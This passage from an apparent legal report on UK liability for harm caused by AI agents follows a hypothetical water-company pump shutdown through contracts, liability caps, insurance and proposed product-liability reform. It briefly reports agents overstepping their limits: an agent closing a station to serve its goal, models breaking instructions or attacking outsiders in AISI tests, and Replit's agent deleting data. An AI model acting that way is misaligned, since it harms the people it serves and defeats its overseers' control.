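The water company's tests cover only the version of the model it had when it ran them. OpenAI may update its services periodically. It promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and a customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made the model more likely to shut down pumps would not obviously reduce what the service can do, so OpenAI might not have to notify the water company. Microsoft may also make "commercially reasonable" changes to its online services.

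An integrator that promised the water company a stable agent would then be in breach because of something the vendor did. The integrator can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model, where the vendor sells one, and by agreeing to repeat the acceptance tests before moving to another version. The contract should specify who pays for the repeat tests, because a vendor may retire the old version before the water company is ready. It should also cover a sudden loss of access to the model. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services, and accepts no liability for the consequences.

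#### Passing terms down the chain

An integrator will try to put the vendor's conditions into its own contract with the water company. It has little choice about including the usage rules, because it answers to the vendor for what the water company does with the model.

The chain can also include companies the integrator has never dealt with. Microsoft offers Meta's Llama models to its customers on terms that require them to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models. A water company that accepted "all applicable third-party terms" in an integrator's contract might agree to an indemnity like this without reading it. The company would be safer asking for the full list of terms and refusing any obligations that the integrator ought to bear.

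### Who bears the £4 million

Suppose the integrator's contract with the water company caps the integrator's liability at one year's fees, £400,000, and the vendor's contract with the integrator caps the vendor's liability at £50,000. English law governs both contracts. The water company at first bears the whole £4 million loss, including what it pays its customers. It can show that the integrator's breach caused the loss, and the integrator can show the same of the vendor's breach.

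| What happens | Water company | Integrator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both caps hold | £3.6 million | £350,000 | £50,000 |
| Only the integrator's cap fails | £0 | £3.95 million | £50,000 |
| Only the vendor's cap fails | £3.6 million | £0 | £400,000 |
| Both caps fail | £0 | £0 | £4 million |

If both caps hold, the integrator pays the water company £400,000 and recovers £50,000 of it from the vendor. The water company bears the remaining 90% of the loss.

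In the third row, removing the vendor's cap does not help the water company, because the integrator can claim from the vendor only what it has lost itself, and its own cap limits that loss to £400,000. The water company's lawyers should therefore focus on the integrator's cap.

The integrator may also recover less from the vendor than the table shows, because a cap is only the maximum the vendor could owe. A vendor that supplied its model without any warranty may not have broken its contract, in which case the integrator would bear the full £400,000.

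#### When a cap is unreasonable

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which has a separate part for Scotland, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can limit its liability for other losses caused by negligence, including careless work under a contract, only if the limit is reasonable. The same test applies to other breaches of contract where the customer dealt on the supplier's standard terms.

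The supplier has to prove that the cap was reasonable when the parties signed. Courts consider the parties' bargaining strength and whether the customer could have gone elsewhere. For a cap set at a fixed sum, they also consider what the supplier could afford and whether it could have bought insurance.

Courts have enforced some caps on software suppliers' liability and rejected others. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a council lost about £1.3 million because of an error in software for collecting a local tax. The court rejected the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at roughly the contract price of £105,000 against a claim for £5.5 million. Both sides were experienced businesses that had negotiated over the terms, and the court was reluctant to release one of them from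 what it had agreed.

The water company looks more like Watford Electronics. It is large, has lawyers and could have insured its own pumps, so the £400,000 cap would probably hold. The company would have a better case against it if every integrator had insisted on similar terms, or if this integrator had £5 million of insurance and never mentioned it. A small business that bought an invoicing agent on terms it could not change would also have a better case.

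If a cap fails, the integrator becomes liable without limit, because a court does not replace the cap with a fairer one. A sensible integrator might therefore offer £2 million instead of defending £400,000. A court could still reduce the damages if the water company was also careless. A&O Shearman reports the UKJT's view that this is more likely in commercial disputes, for example where a user ignored instructions or did not step in when errors first appeared. If the court put 40% of the fault on the water company, it would bear £1.6 million, the integrator £2.35 million and the vendor £50,000. If the integrator's cap held, the same finding would make no difference, because 60% of £4 million is still far above £400,000.

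The Act may not help an integrator against a vendor whose contract is governed by Irish law. English courts still apply the Act if the vendor chose foreign law wholly or mainly to evade it, but that would be hard to prove against a vendor that serves Europe from Dublin.

#### When an outsider sues all three

Now suppose the water company loses very little, but a chemical works loses its cooling water when the station closes. Its plant overheats and suffers £4 million of physical damage. The works has no contract with any of the three companies and sues them all in negligence.

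If the court finds all three liable, the works can collect the full £4 million from any one of them. Whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland has a similar rule in a 1940 Act. The court sets each company's share at what is "just and equitable" given its responsibility for the damage. Suppose it sets the shares at 50% for the water company, 40% for the integrator and 10% for the vendor.

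| Effect of the contracts | Water company | Integrator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £2 million | £1.6 million | £400,000 |
| Water company pays first, and the integrator's cap covers contribution | £3.2 million | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Neither cap covers contribution, and the integrator has indemnified the vendor | £2 million | £2 million | £0 |

The works gets its money in every row. The contracts affect only how the three companies share the bill, because the 1978 Act preserves any indemnity between them and any term that expressly limits contribution. In the second row, the water company can recover only £400,000 from the integrator. It can still recover the vendor's full 10%, because it has no contract with the vendor and so never agreed to a cap.

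The third row shows the effect of the indemnities that customers give vendors. Customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to applications they build on its models, and Microsoft against claims related to high-risk use. Under either indemnity, the vendor could probably pass its £400,000 share to the integrator. The 1977 Act gives the integrator little protection, since it mainly controls terms that limit a business's liability to its own customer or victim, not terms that settle which of two businesses will pay a third party.

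These figures assume that the vendor owed the works a duty of care, which is doubtful. They also assume physical damage, since outsiders who lost only trade would normally have no claim, and so there would be no liability to divide.

### Whether the vendors' terms are fair

Vendors can fairly say that the customer chooses the agent's task and permissions. A vendor that earns £50,000 from an integrator cannot sensibly accept liability for a town's water supply, and if it had to, it would raise its prices for everyone or refuse to serve infrastructure companies. It also sells the same model to thousands of businesses, so a single fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

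Customers answer that they cannot inspect or change the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to reverse engineer their services. The vendor can alter the model after the customer has tested it, and may know about faults that the customer cannot find. A cap based on fees is also unrelated to the size of the harm, and a vendor whose liability is capped at 12 months' fees has a weaker financial reason to prevent a disaster than the company whose pumps are at risk.

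The vendors have the better argument in the pumping station case, because the mistake was letting a scheduler close a station, which would have been wrong with any vendor's model. The customers' argument is better when the agent breaks a clear instruction, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in AISI's simulation.

The copyright indemnities suggest a workable way to divide liability. Vendors accept that risk largely because they, not their customers, chose the training data. By the same reasoning, a vendor could accept a higher liability cap for losses caused by a change it made without notice or a fault it knew about and did not disclose, while the customer bears losses caused by the permissions it gave the agent.

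### Clauses to negotiate

Until vendors offer something like that, a customer's best protection is a set of specific duties that make the loss less likely and easier to investigate. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* recommends that a business decide before launch what an agent may do alone, what needs approval, how it will log decisions and who can stop it. Deloitte presents these as internal rules, but a business that buys its agent from an integrator needs most of them in the contract as well.

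| Clause | What the water company might ask for | What may stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | A list of permitted commands, and no additions without its signature | Little, since the integrator controls the permissions |
| Logs | Records of every action, instruction and model version, kept for at least six years | The vendor may hold some of the records and delete them sooner |
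| Stop rights | Power to disconnect the agent at any time without paying a penalty | The integrator may want its fees to continue |
| Incident notice | A warning within hours, including of near misses | The vendor may not promise the integrator the same |
| Audit | Access to records and staff for the company and its regulator | Vendors rarely let customers examine a model |
| Named standard | Conformity with ETSI EN 304 223, including its recommendations | There is no settled method of checking |

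The usual time limit for a contract claim in England is six years, so if logs are kept for less time, the water company could have a valid claim but no evidence. The water company also needs to be told of incidents quickly, because it may have 24 hours to notify its regulator if the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law.

An audit clause will probably tell the customer less than it hopes. OpenAI will give customers a copy of its latest independent audit report once a year, but the report covers its security controls and would not help anyone predict how an agent will operate a pump. The ETSI standard may not cover a shutdown that no attacker caused, so the water company would need the promise about a minimum number of running pumps as well as a clause naming the standard.

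These duties are worth less if the £400,000 cap applies to breaches of them. The parties can agree a higher cap for the breaches that matter most. If the cap were £2 million for giving the agent a permission not on the list, the water company would bear £2 million of the loss instead of £3.6 million. The integrator would probably charge more for this, and would be wise to check its insurance before agreeing.

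### What insurers cover

An integrator normally relies on professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims that its work was careless. The water company might claim on its property, public liability or cyber policy. Many such policies do not mention AI, so both sides are left to argue after the loss about whether the old wording covers it. Some cyber policies pay only after an attack or a security breach, so they may not cover the closure of the station by an agent using a permission it had. A policy that also covers system failure would be more useful, but only if the insurer accepted that a system acting within its permissions had failed.

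Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. UK insurers write their own terms, so neither document determines what a British water company's policy covers, but its broker should check for similar wording at each renewal.

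Others sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025, Armilla has offered a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI for longer. This insurance relies on first measuring the system's normal performance, so it suits a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% better than an agent that makes one disastrous decision after months of good ones.

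A business also has to tell its insurer about the agent. The Insurance Act 2015, which applies across the UK, requires a business to give a fair presentation of the risk before it buys or renews a policy. If the business didn't disclose that software could stop its pumps without approval, and the insurer would have charged twice the premium had it known, the insurer may be entitled to pay only half the claim.

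Integrators also risk being uninsured for the indemnities they give to vendors. Liability policies often exclude obligations that a business has only because it agreed to them by contract. If an integrator agreed to pay its vendor's share of an outsider's claim, with no cap, its insurer could refuse to pay that share while covering the rest of the integrator's £2 million bill.

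## Proposals to move liability towards developers

Contracts and insurance divide a loss among companies that chose to do business with each other. A person injured by an agent has usually made no such choice, and may have no claim if every company behind the agent took reasonable care. One remedy is to make the AI's developer pay even if it was not careless. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed a version of this for consumers in October 2026. Parliament has already gone further for self-driving vehicles, although most of that scheme is not yet in operation. Neither would do much to help a business that loses money because of an agent it bought.

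### The liability gap

The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025) describes a liability gap, where no person or company is liable for harm that an AI system caused, but makes no proposals for reform. The gap can arise because the system has no legal personality and each person or company involved may have a good defence. A longer supply chain makes it harder to decide who should be responsible. The chain may include firms that prepare data and specialists who retrain models, as well as developers and integrators (PPC Land, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*).

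The term covers two problems that need different remedies. Sometimes the system causes harm even though everybody was careful, and the victim gets nothing unless liability does not depend on fault. In other cases somebody was careless but the victim cannot prove it, and easier rules of proof could be enough. The UKJT's view that existing law is sufficient, as summarised by A&O Shearman, is more convincing about problems of proof than about harm without fault.

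### Legal personality for AI systems

The Law Commission ends its paper with the "potentially radical option" of making some AI systems legal persons, as companies already are. Victims could then sue the agent itself. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission says this could fill liability gaps, encourage research by separating developers from their systems' liabilities, and give the systems a reason to avoid liability. But developers might use their systems as "liability shields", and it would be complicated to let an AI system hold the money needed to pay claims.

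The main difficulty with making an agent a legal person is compensating its victims. If the water company's agent were a legal person with no money, its victims could win in court and collect nothing. If the law made somebody fund or insure the agent, that money would compensate the victims, but Parliament could require either without making the agent a legal person. The benefit to research would come at the victims' expense, and developers can already limit their risk by setting up a subsidiary. Whether an agent would change its behaviour to avoid a court judgment depends on how its developer trained it, so it makes more sense to give the incentive to the developer.

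Somebody would also have to decide which systems qualify, whether they need owners as companies have shareholders, and what standard of care to expect of a system that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The Law Commission doubted in 2025 that any system was advanced enough to justify the change. Models are far more capable now, but the objections about money and liability shields would apply however capable a system was.

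### Product liability today

Liability without fault already exists for defective products. Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has a similar Order. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The claim is usually against the producer, the importer or a company that put its own brand on the product, and none of them can use a contract to exclude this liability.

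In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, some of them when no test could detect the virus in donated blood. The High Court still held that the infected blood was defective, and it rejected the "development risks" defence, which protects a producer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence failed because doctors knew that some blood was infected, even though they could not tell which bags. Developers of AI models are in a similar position, since they know that their models sometimes ignore instructions but cannot predict when. Later judges have disagreed with parts of the decision, so a developer could still contest liability.

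However, an agent may not count as a product. The Act covers "any goods or electricity", and Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) explains that this definition focuses on tangible things. Software built into a pump is probably covered as part of the pump, but software that a customer downloads or uses over the internet probably isn't. In *St Albans v ICL*, the case about the council's tax software, one of the appeal judges thought that a disk carrying a program counted as goods but the program alone did not. On that view, an injured person's rights could depend on whether the software came on a disk, which is hard to justify.

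The Act also excludes most business losses. It covers property damage only if the property is of a kind people ordinarily use privately and the claimant meant to use it mainly that way. It does not cover damage to the product itself or pure economic loss.

Even consumers whose claims clearly fall within the Act find it hard to use. There are few reported cases, and *Product liability*, the Law Commission's web page for its review, refers to "significant evidential hurdles" in proving defect and causation.

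### The Law Commission's consultation

The Law Commission published its proposals on 8 October 2026 and will take responses until 14 January 2027. It expects to make final recommendations in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

#### What counts as a product, and who made it

Under the Law Commission's proposals, software and AI systems would count as products however the supplier delivered them. The Commission also asks whether AI models should count as products in their own right. The proposed catch-all category covers things "designed or developed to perform a specific function for users", according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), and a vendor could argue that a general-purpose model has no specific function. Open-source developers would have no special exemption if somebody supplied their model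 commercially.

The list of people who can be liable would grow to include a product's developer and anyone who substantially modifies it. If a defective component goes into a finished product, the producers of both could be liable. In the pumping station case, the integrator would be the producer of the agent, and the vendor would be the producer of the model, which is a component of the agent.

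Many vendors are abroad, so the Law Commission would also let claimants sue a foreign company's authorised representative in the UK. But The Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) reports that this would apply only if there were no UK producer, importer or business selling the product under its own brand. An injured person might therefore find it much easier to sue an integrator in Leeds than a vendor in California, even if the fault was in the model.

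#### Defects that appear after supply

Under the present Act, a producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. This works for products such as kettles, which the maker cannot alter after they leave the factory. But an AI vendor could supply a safe model, introduce a defect by changing it six months later, and then claim the defence.

The Law Commission would remove this defence where the producer made or authorised the modification, or failed to supply a software update. A court would also consider how far the producer kept control after supply and whether it used that control to deal with a risk. A product would not become defective just because somebody later supplied a safer one, so the vendor would not have to give every customer its newest model.

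#### When an agent is defective

Courts would have a list of principles for deciding whether a product was unsafe, and two of them suit agents well. Under the first, a court would consider whether the producer could reasonably have removed or reduced the risk without losing the product's benefits. A fixed minimum number of running pumps would have done that easily. Under the second, it would consider whether the product was materially riskier than others then available that offered similar or greater benefits. A claimant could use evidence such as AISI's comparison of eight models, in which some often attacked outsiders and others never did.

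According to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the law on defects developed for products with a fixed condition, whereas AI products exhibit "behavior". Courts judge the behaviour of people and companies by whether they were careless, a test that cannot be applied to a product.

The Law Commission's principles do not settle whether an AI agent's errors should be compared with a product's defects or an employee's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous decision in 100,000. A kettle that explodes is defective even if only one in 100,000 does so, but an employee who makes one mistake in 100,000 decisions may be the best the company has ever had. Comparing the agent with other agents avoids this choice only when a safer one was on sale.

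#### The presumption of defect

The Law Commission proposes special rules for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The claimant would need an arguable case based on facts that are not fanciful. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains that the defendant would then have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% of the usual amount, or take on the burden of proving that the product was not defective.

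Suppose full compensation would be £200,000. A developer that accepted the defect would pay about £100,000. One that contested it would pay nothing if it won and £200,000 if it lost. Ignoring legal costs, a developer should contest the defect only if it thinks it has a better than even chance of winning.

This proposal would help claimants who now receive nothing because they cannot get the evidence. But it would wrongly favour developers whose own records show that their model was dangerous. They have the most to gain from accepting, because they would pay half of what they would otherwise probably pay in full. The 50% is adjustable, and the final scheme should raise it where the developer knew about the fault.

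The presumption would cover only the defect. Claimants would still have to prove that the defect caused their injury, although the Law Commission has asked for views on this requirement. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has presumptions for both defect and causation.

EU countries and Northern Ireland must write the new directive into law by 9 December 2026. It covers software, including cloud services, in products that reach the market after that date. Someone injured by a new AI agent in Northern Ireland may therefore be able to claim without proving fault years before someone in Great Britain can.

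### An injured customer and a business out of pocket

If a customer on home dialysis became seriously ill when the water stopped on the night of the shutdown, their best claim at present would be in negligence against the water company, which was careless about the agent's permissions. Under the proposals, the customer could also sue the integrator without proving carelessness, by showing that an agent able to close a whole station on its own was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

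The integrator would argue that the agent was safe and the water company misused it. That defence should fail if the integrator designed the agent's permissions, because they were part of the product it supplied. If the water company had instead given the agent the power to stop pumps a month later, the danger would come from how the company used the product, and the customer would again have to rely on negligence. A business that only uses an agent is not its producer, so the reform would put no new liability on the water company for this injury.

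The other losses from that night would fare much worse.

| Loss | Under the 1987 Act now | Under the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis customer's injury | Doubtful, because the agent may not be a product | Recoverable if the agent was defective |
| Damaged boiler in a house that is also an office | Doubtful for the same reason, and only if the use is mainly private | Recoverable, less a share for the office use |
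| Ruined cloth at the dye works | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| The dye works' lost trade | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Water company's repairs and emergency supplies | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

The exclusion of professional data has a similar effect. The Law Commission's proposed reform would compensate people for lost or corrupted data, but not for data they use professionally. A family could claim if an agent wiped their photographs, but the owner of the list of business contacts that Replit's agent deleted in 2025 could not have claimed for it even if the loss had been permanent.

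Strict liability for defective models might also benefit a deploying business indirectly. If the dialysis customer sued the water company and won, the company could claim a contribution from others liable for the same injury. Today a vendor can argue that it owed the customer no duty of care. That argument would not help if the vendor were strictly liable for a defective model, so the water company could recover something from the vendor.

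If the integrator has agreed to indemnify the vendor, the cost could then move again, this time to the integrator, because the ban on excluding liability protects the injured person but does not cancel agreements between businesses. A reform meant to make developers pay could therefore leave integrators with much of the cost. Parliament would have to limit such indemnities to prevent this, and the Law Commission's main proposals do not include such a limit.

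Some businesses that deploy agents would take on more liability. A water company that gave households a leak-detection agent under its own name would be supplying a product, and might be liable for injuries the agent caused even if another firm wrote all the software.

### Self-driving vehicles

Parliament has already legislated on who is responsible for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* grew out of a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission. McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, described the report as a shift away from the human driver as the main focus of accountability. The Act covers England, Wales and Scotland but not Northern Ireland (Lewis Silkin, *Green light for self-driving cars*, 2024).

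Before a vehicle can count as self-driving, the government must authorise it and identify the features that let it drive safely and legally without a person in control. The Act aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to meet the requirements for authorisation. This company will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must show that it has the money and the ability to do the job.

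Some vehicles will still have a person who may need to take over. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" and gives them immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. But they must still be fit to drive, and must take control if the vehicle signals them to and gives them enough time. Where nobody on board has that role, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must watch for problems during the journey and respond to them.

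The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a vehicle that causes an accident while driving itself to pay the injured person, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which leaves any dispute about the software to companies that can afford it.

The weakness in the 1987 Act matters again in that later argument. In *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, Bevan (2019) drafted a response agreeing that the way the Act applies to defective vehicle software needed review. If software is not a product, an insurer may have to prove that the developer was negligent or bear the loss.

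The government can also issue a "redress notice" if a regulated company breaks a requirement and road users suffer as a result. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that this covers even "inconvenience" and "annoyance", which is far broader than negligence law.

Much of this is still waiting for regulations. The 2018 Act is in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), but its insurance rule applies only to vehicles that the government has officially recognised as self-driving, and there do not appear to be any yet. New rules on tampering with self-driving software began on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May. Restrictions on marketing a vehicle as self-driving start on 7 January 2027, according to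 Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The authorisation scheme and the immunity do not appear to be operating yet, and the government has been aiming for the second half of 2027. British courts therefore have not yet applied this division of responsibility to a serious crash.

### Which parts would suit agents in a business

| For vehicles | Equivalent for an agent | Main obstacle |
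|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | One company registered as answerable for how the agent behaves | Customers change what an agent can do |
| Licensed operator | The business or contractor that monitors the agent | Few sectors license their companies |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge | Protection for an employee who watches the agent | The agent has to know when to ask for help |
| Insurer pays first | Compulsory insurance for agents that could injure people | Nobody keeps a register of agents |

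Authorisation is the hardest part to copy. Driving is one task, the roads are much the same for everybody, and a self-driving car can be compared with millions of human drivers. An agent's task depends on its goal and permissions, which the customer may change every week. If the water company connected a scheduling agent to a new set of valves, the company registered as responsible would be liable for a system it had never tested. Authorisation could work for a narrow product, such as an agent that only runs pumps within fixed limits, but it would be almost meaningless for a general office agent.

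The licensed operator's duties would transfer more easily. A water company already needs a licence, and a regulator could require it to have trained staff watch any agent that controls pumps. For an ordinary business with an invoicing agent, a licence would cost more than the risk justifies.

The immunity is attractive because it would directly protect the night engineer who has to watch 300 schedule changes. Parliament accepted that a person told to rely on a machine should not be punished for what it does, provided they respond to its requests for help. An employer could adopt the same rule in its disciplinary policy now, without legislation. However, the rule would work only if the agent detected the problem, and the pumping station agent did not request help because closing the station served its goal.

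The most valuable feature of vehicle insurance to copy would be compensating victims first and settling who is liable afterwards. This works for vehicles because insurance is compulsory, every vehicle has a registration number, and insurers have a century of data on crashes. Agents have none of these. Car accidents also happen one at a time, whereas a fault in a popular model could cause many failures at once. The scheme could sensibly start with agents that control machinery in essential services, where there are few companies and a clear risk of injury.

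Even this would not compensate the dye works for its lost trade, because the 2018 Act covers death, injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. It covers more than the 1987 Act because it includes business property, such as a shop window, as well as private property, such as a car.

### Should developers pay?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a fault in a model, that is nearly always the developer, because it can correct the fault once for every customer, whereas customers can only build their own defences around it. The developer also holds the test results and training records. AISI's comparison of models supports this argument.

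Developers can also spread the cost of a serious injury, which the injured person cannot do. According to Marks & Clerk, the Law Commission says one of the original reasons for strict liability was that manufacturers can spread costs by insuring or by charging all their customers a little more. For example, a vendor with 10,000 business customers that expected to pay injured people £1 million a year could cover this by charging each customer an extra £100 a year.

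Developers can answer that Calabresi's test often makes the deploying business liable. In the pumping station case, that business needed only to refuse one permission to prevent the accident. If developers paid for accidents like this, customers with harmless uses would subsidise companies that connect models to pumps. Businesses would also have less reason to be careful about the permissions they grant.

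Liability can also drive suppliers away. In the 1980s several American manufacturers stopped making the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough after many lawsuits. In response, Congress created a fund in 1986, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured children without a finding of fault. Small AI developers would be the most likely to leave the market or refuse customers in health and infrastructure, because they cannot absorb a large claim. British ministers already worry about losing access to the most advanced models.

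Few organisations have published a full response to the October proposals, and the early reactions mostly reflect the interests of those making them. Freshfields, in *Changes on the horizon*, written for business clients before the consultation opened, saw hints of a more pro-consumer balance in the review and welcomed the Law Commission's promise to take innovation into account. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents claimants' lawyers, wants online marketplaces to be jointly and severally liable for what others sell through them, so that a consumer could recover full compensation from the marketplace. It argued for this in *The UK's new product safety framework* (2026), a response to a separate government consultation. Neither organisation addresses businesses that buy an agent for their own use.

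The case for strict liability is strong for people an agent injures, because they chose neither the model nor its permissions. It is much weaker for the water company's own losses, because the company could have tested the agent, insured against its failure or refused to buy it, and would have much less reason to take these precautions if its losses were covered automatically. The Law Commission's focus on consumers is therefore reasonable, although it leaves out small businesses, which may have no more bargaining power than a household.

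The fear that developers will withdraw their products is easier to test than most arguments about liability. Once the EU directive applies, the same companies will sell the same models under strict liability in Dublin and Belfast, but in most cases without it in London. If they withhold models or raise prices in Ireland, the evidence should be available before British ministers have to decide.
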